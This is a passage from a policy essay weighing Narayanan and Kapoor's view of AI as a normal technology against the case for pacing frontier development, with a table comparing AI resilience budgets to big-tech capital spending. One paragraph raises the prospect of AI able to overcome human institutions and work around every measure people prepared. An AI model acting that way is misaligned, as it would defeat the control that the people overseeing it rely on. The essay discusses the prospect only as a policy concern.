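Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the frontier is the right place to intervene. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Models can improve in months, but people and institutions take much longer to change how they work. Factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little productivity until they had rearranged their buildings, machines and jobs, which took decades.

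Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to arrive more slowly than its test results suggest, giving societies time to respond. They also think developers are badly placed to prevent misuse. A model that helps to write a persuasive email usually lacks the context to distinguish a salesperson from a criminal. Email providers, browsers and operating systems have more of that context, so they can stop more of the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restricting access to powerful models leaves a society dependent on a few companies and badly prepared if the restriction fails.

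Slow adoption is only partly reassuring, because institutions are slow to adopt protections too. A hospital that takes years to trust an AI system with its patients may take just as long to replace its old computers, while a criminal can try a new tool without anyone's approval. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about institutions, *L* will remain long, which supports premise 2 of the case against racing. A long *L* also means that slowing the frontier by two months would make little difference to a clinic that is two years behind.

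Adoption inside AI companies is a harder case for Kapoor and Narayanan. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI is already speeding up the research of the people who build it, who have few of the reasons hospitals have to delay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

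A working exploit is easy to check, since the attacker either gets in or does not, but persuading a thousand small businesses to change their habits is a much more open-ended task. AI might therefore keep improving at attack while helping much less with this work, which is the slowest part of defence. Kapoor and his co-authors want to reform institutions so that they can adapt faster, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

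Supporters of pacing can accept nearly all of this, but they disagree about the case where AI becomes able to overcome human institutions instead of depending on them to adopt it. Building resilience is useful in either case, but it would be a poor substitute for control of a system that could work around every measure people had prepared.

### What societies spend

Figures for spending on resilience are scattered, and the totals depend on what is included. Bloomberg calculated in February 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $650 billion of capital spending for the year, much of it on AI data centres. Ortutay reported that Anthropic raised another $81 billion by selling shares in November.

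Few public programmes aim specifically at protecting society from AI, and they are tiny by comparison. In 2024 Britain announced grants of up to £8.5 million (about $11 million) for research into making society more resilient to AI's risks. Its AI Security Institute, which mostly tests models and studies their dangers, had about £66 million a year in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised $25 billion in October 2025 for curing diseases and "AI resilience", but gave no deadline and did not say how it would divide the money between them.

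Societies spend far more on protection not designed with AI in mind. In 2025 the research firm Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026. Much of this spending would help against attackers who use AI, since stronger log-ins and reliable backups work whatever tools a criminal uses.

| What counts as resilience | Approximate amount | Capital spending of the four companies for each $1 of it |
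|---|---|---|
| British resilience grants | $11 million in total | $59,000 |
| Budget of Britain's AI Security Institute | $88 million a year | $7,400 |
| Worldwide spending on information security | $240 billion a year | $2.70 |

None of these ratios measures the gap exactly. The grants come from only one country, security budgets cover many things unrelated to AI, and the four companies' data centres serve ordinary customers as well as researchers. Some of the computing power will also run defensive tools.

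Matching investment does not have to mean equal spending. If a defender can offset $10 of an attacker's effort with $1, a much smaller budget is enough. The distribution of the money is more worrying than the amount. Banks and technology companies buy most of their own protection, while a free medical records system with 100,000 users depends on a small group of developers. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cut the budget of CISA, the federal agency that helps American organisations defend their computers, by nearly $500 million, or about a sixth. A government that wanted to reduce exposure quickly could start by helping organisations that have no one to install available patches.
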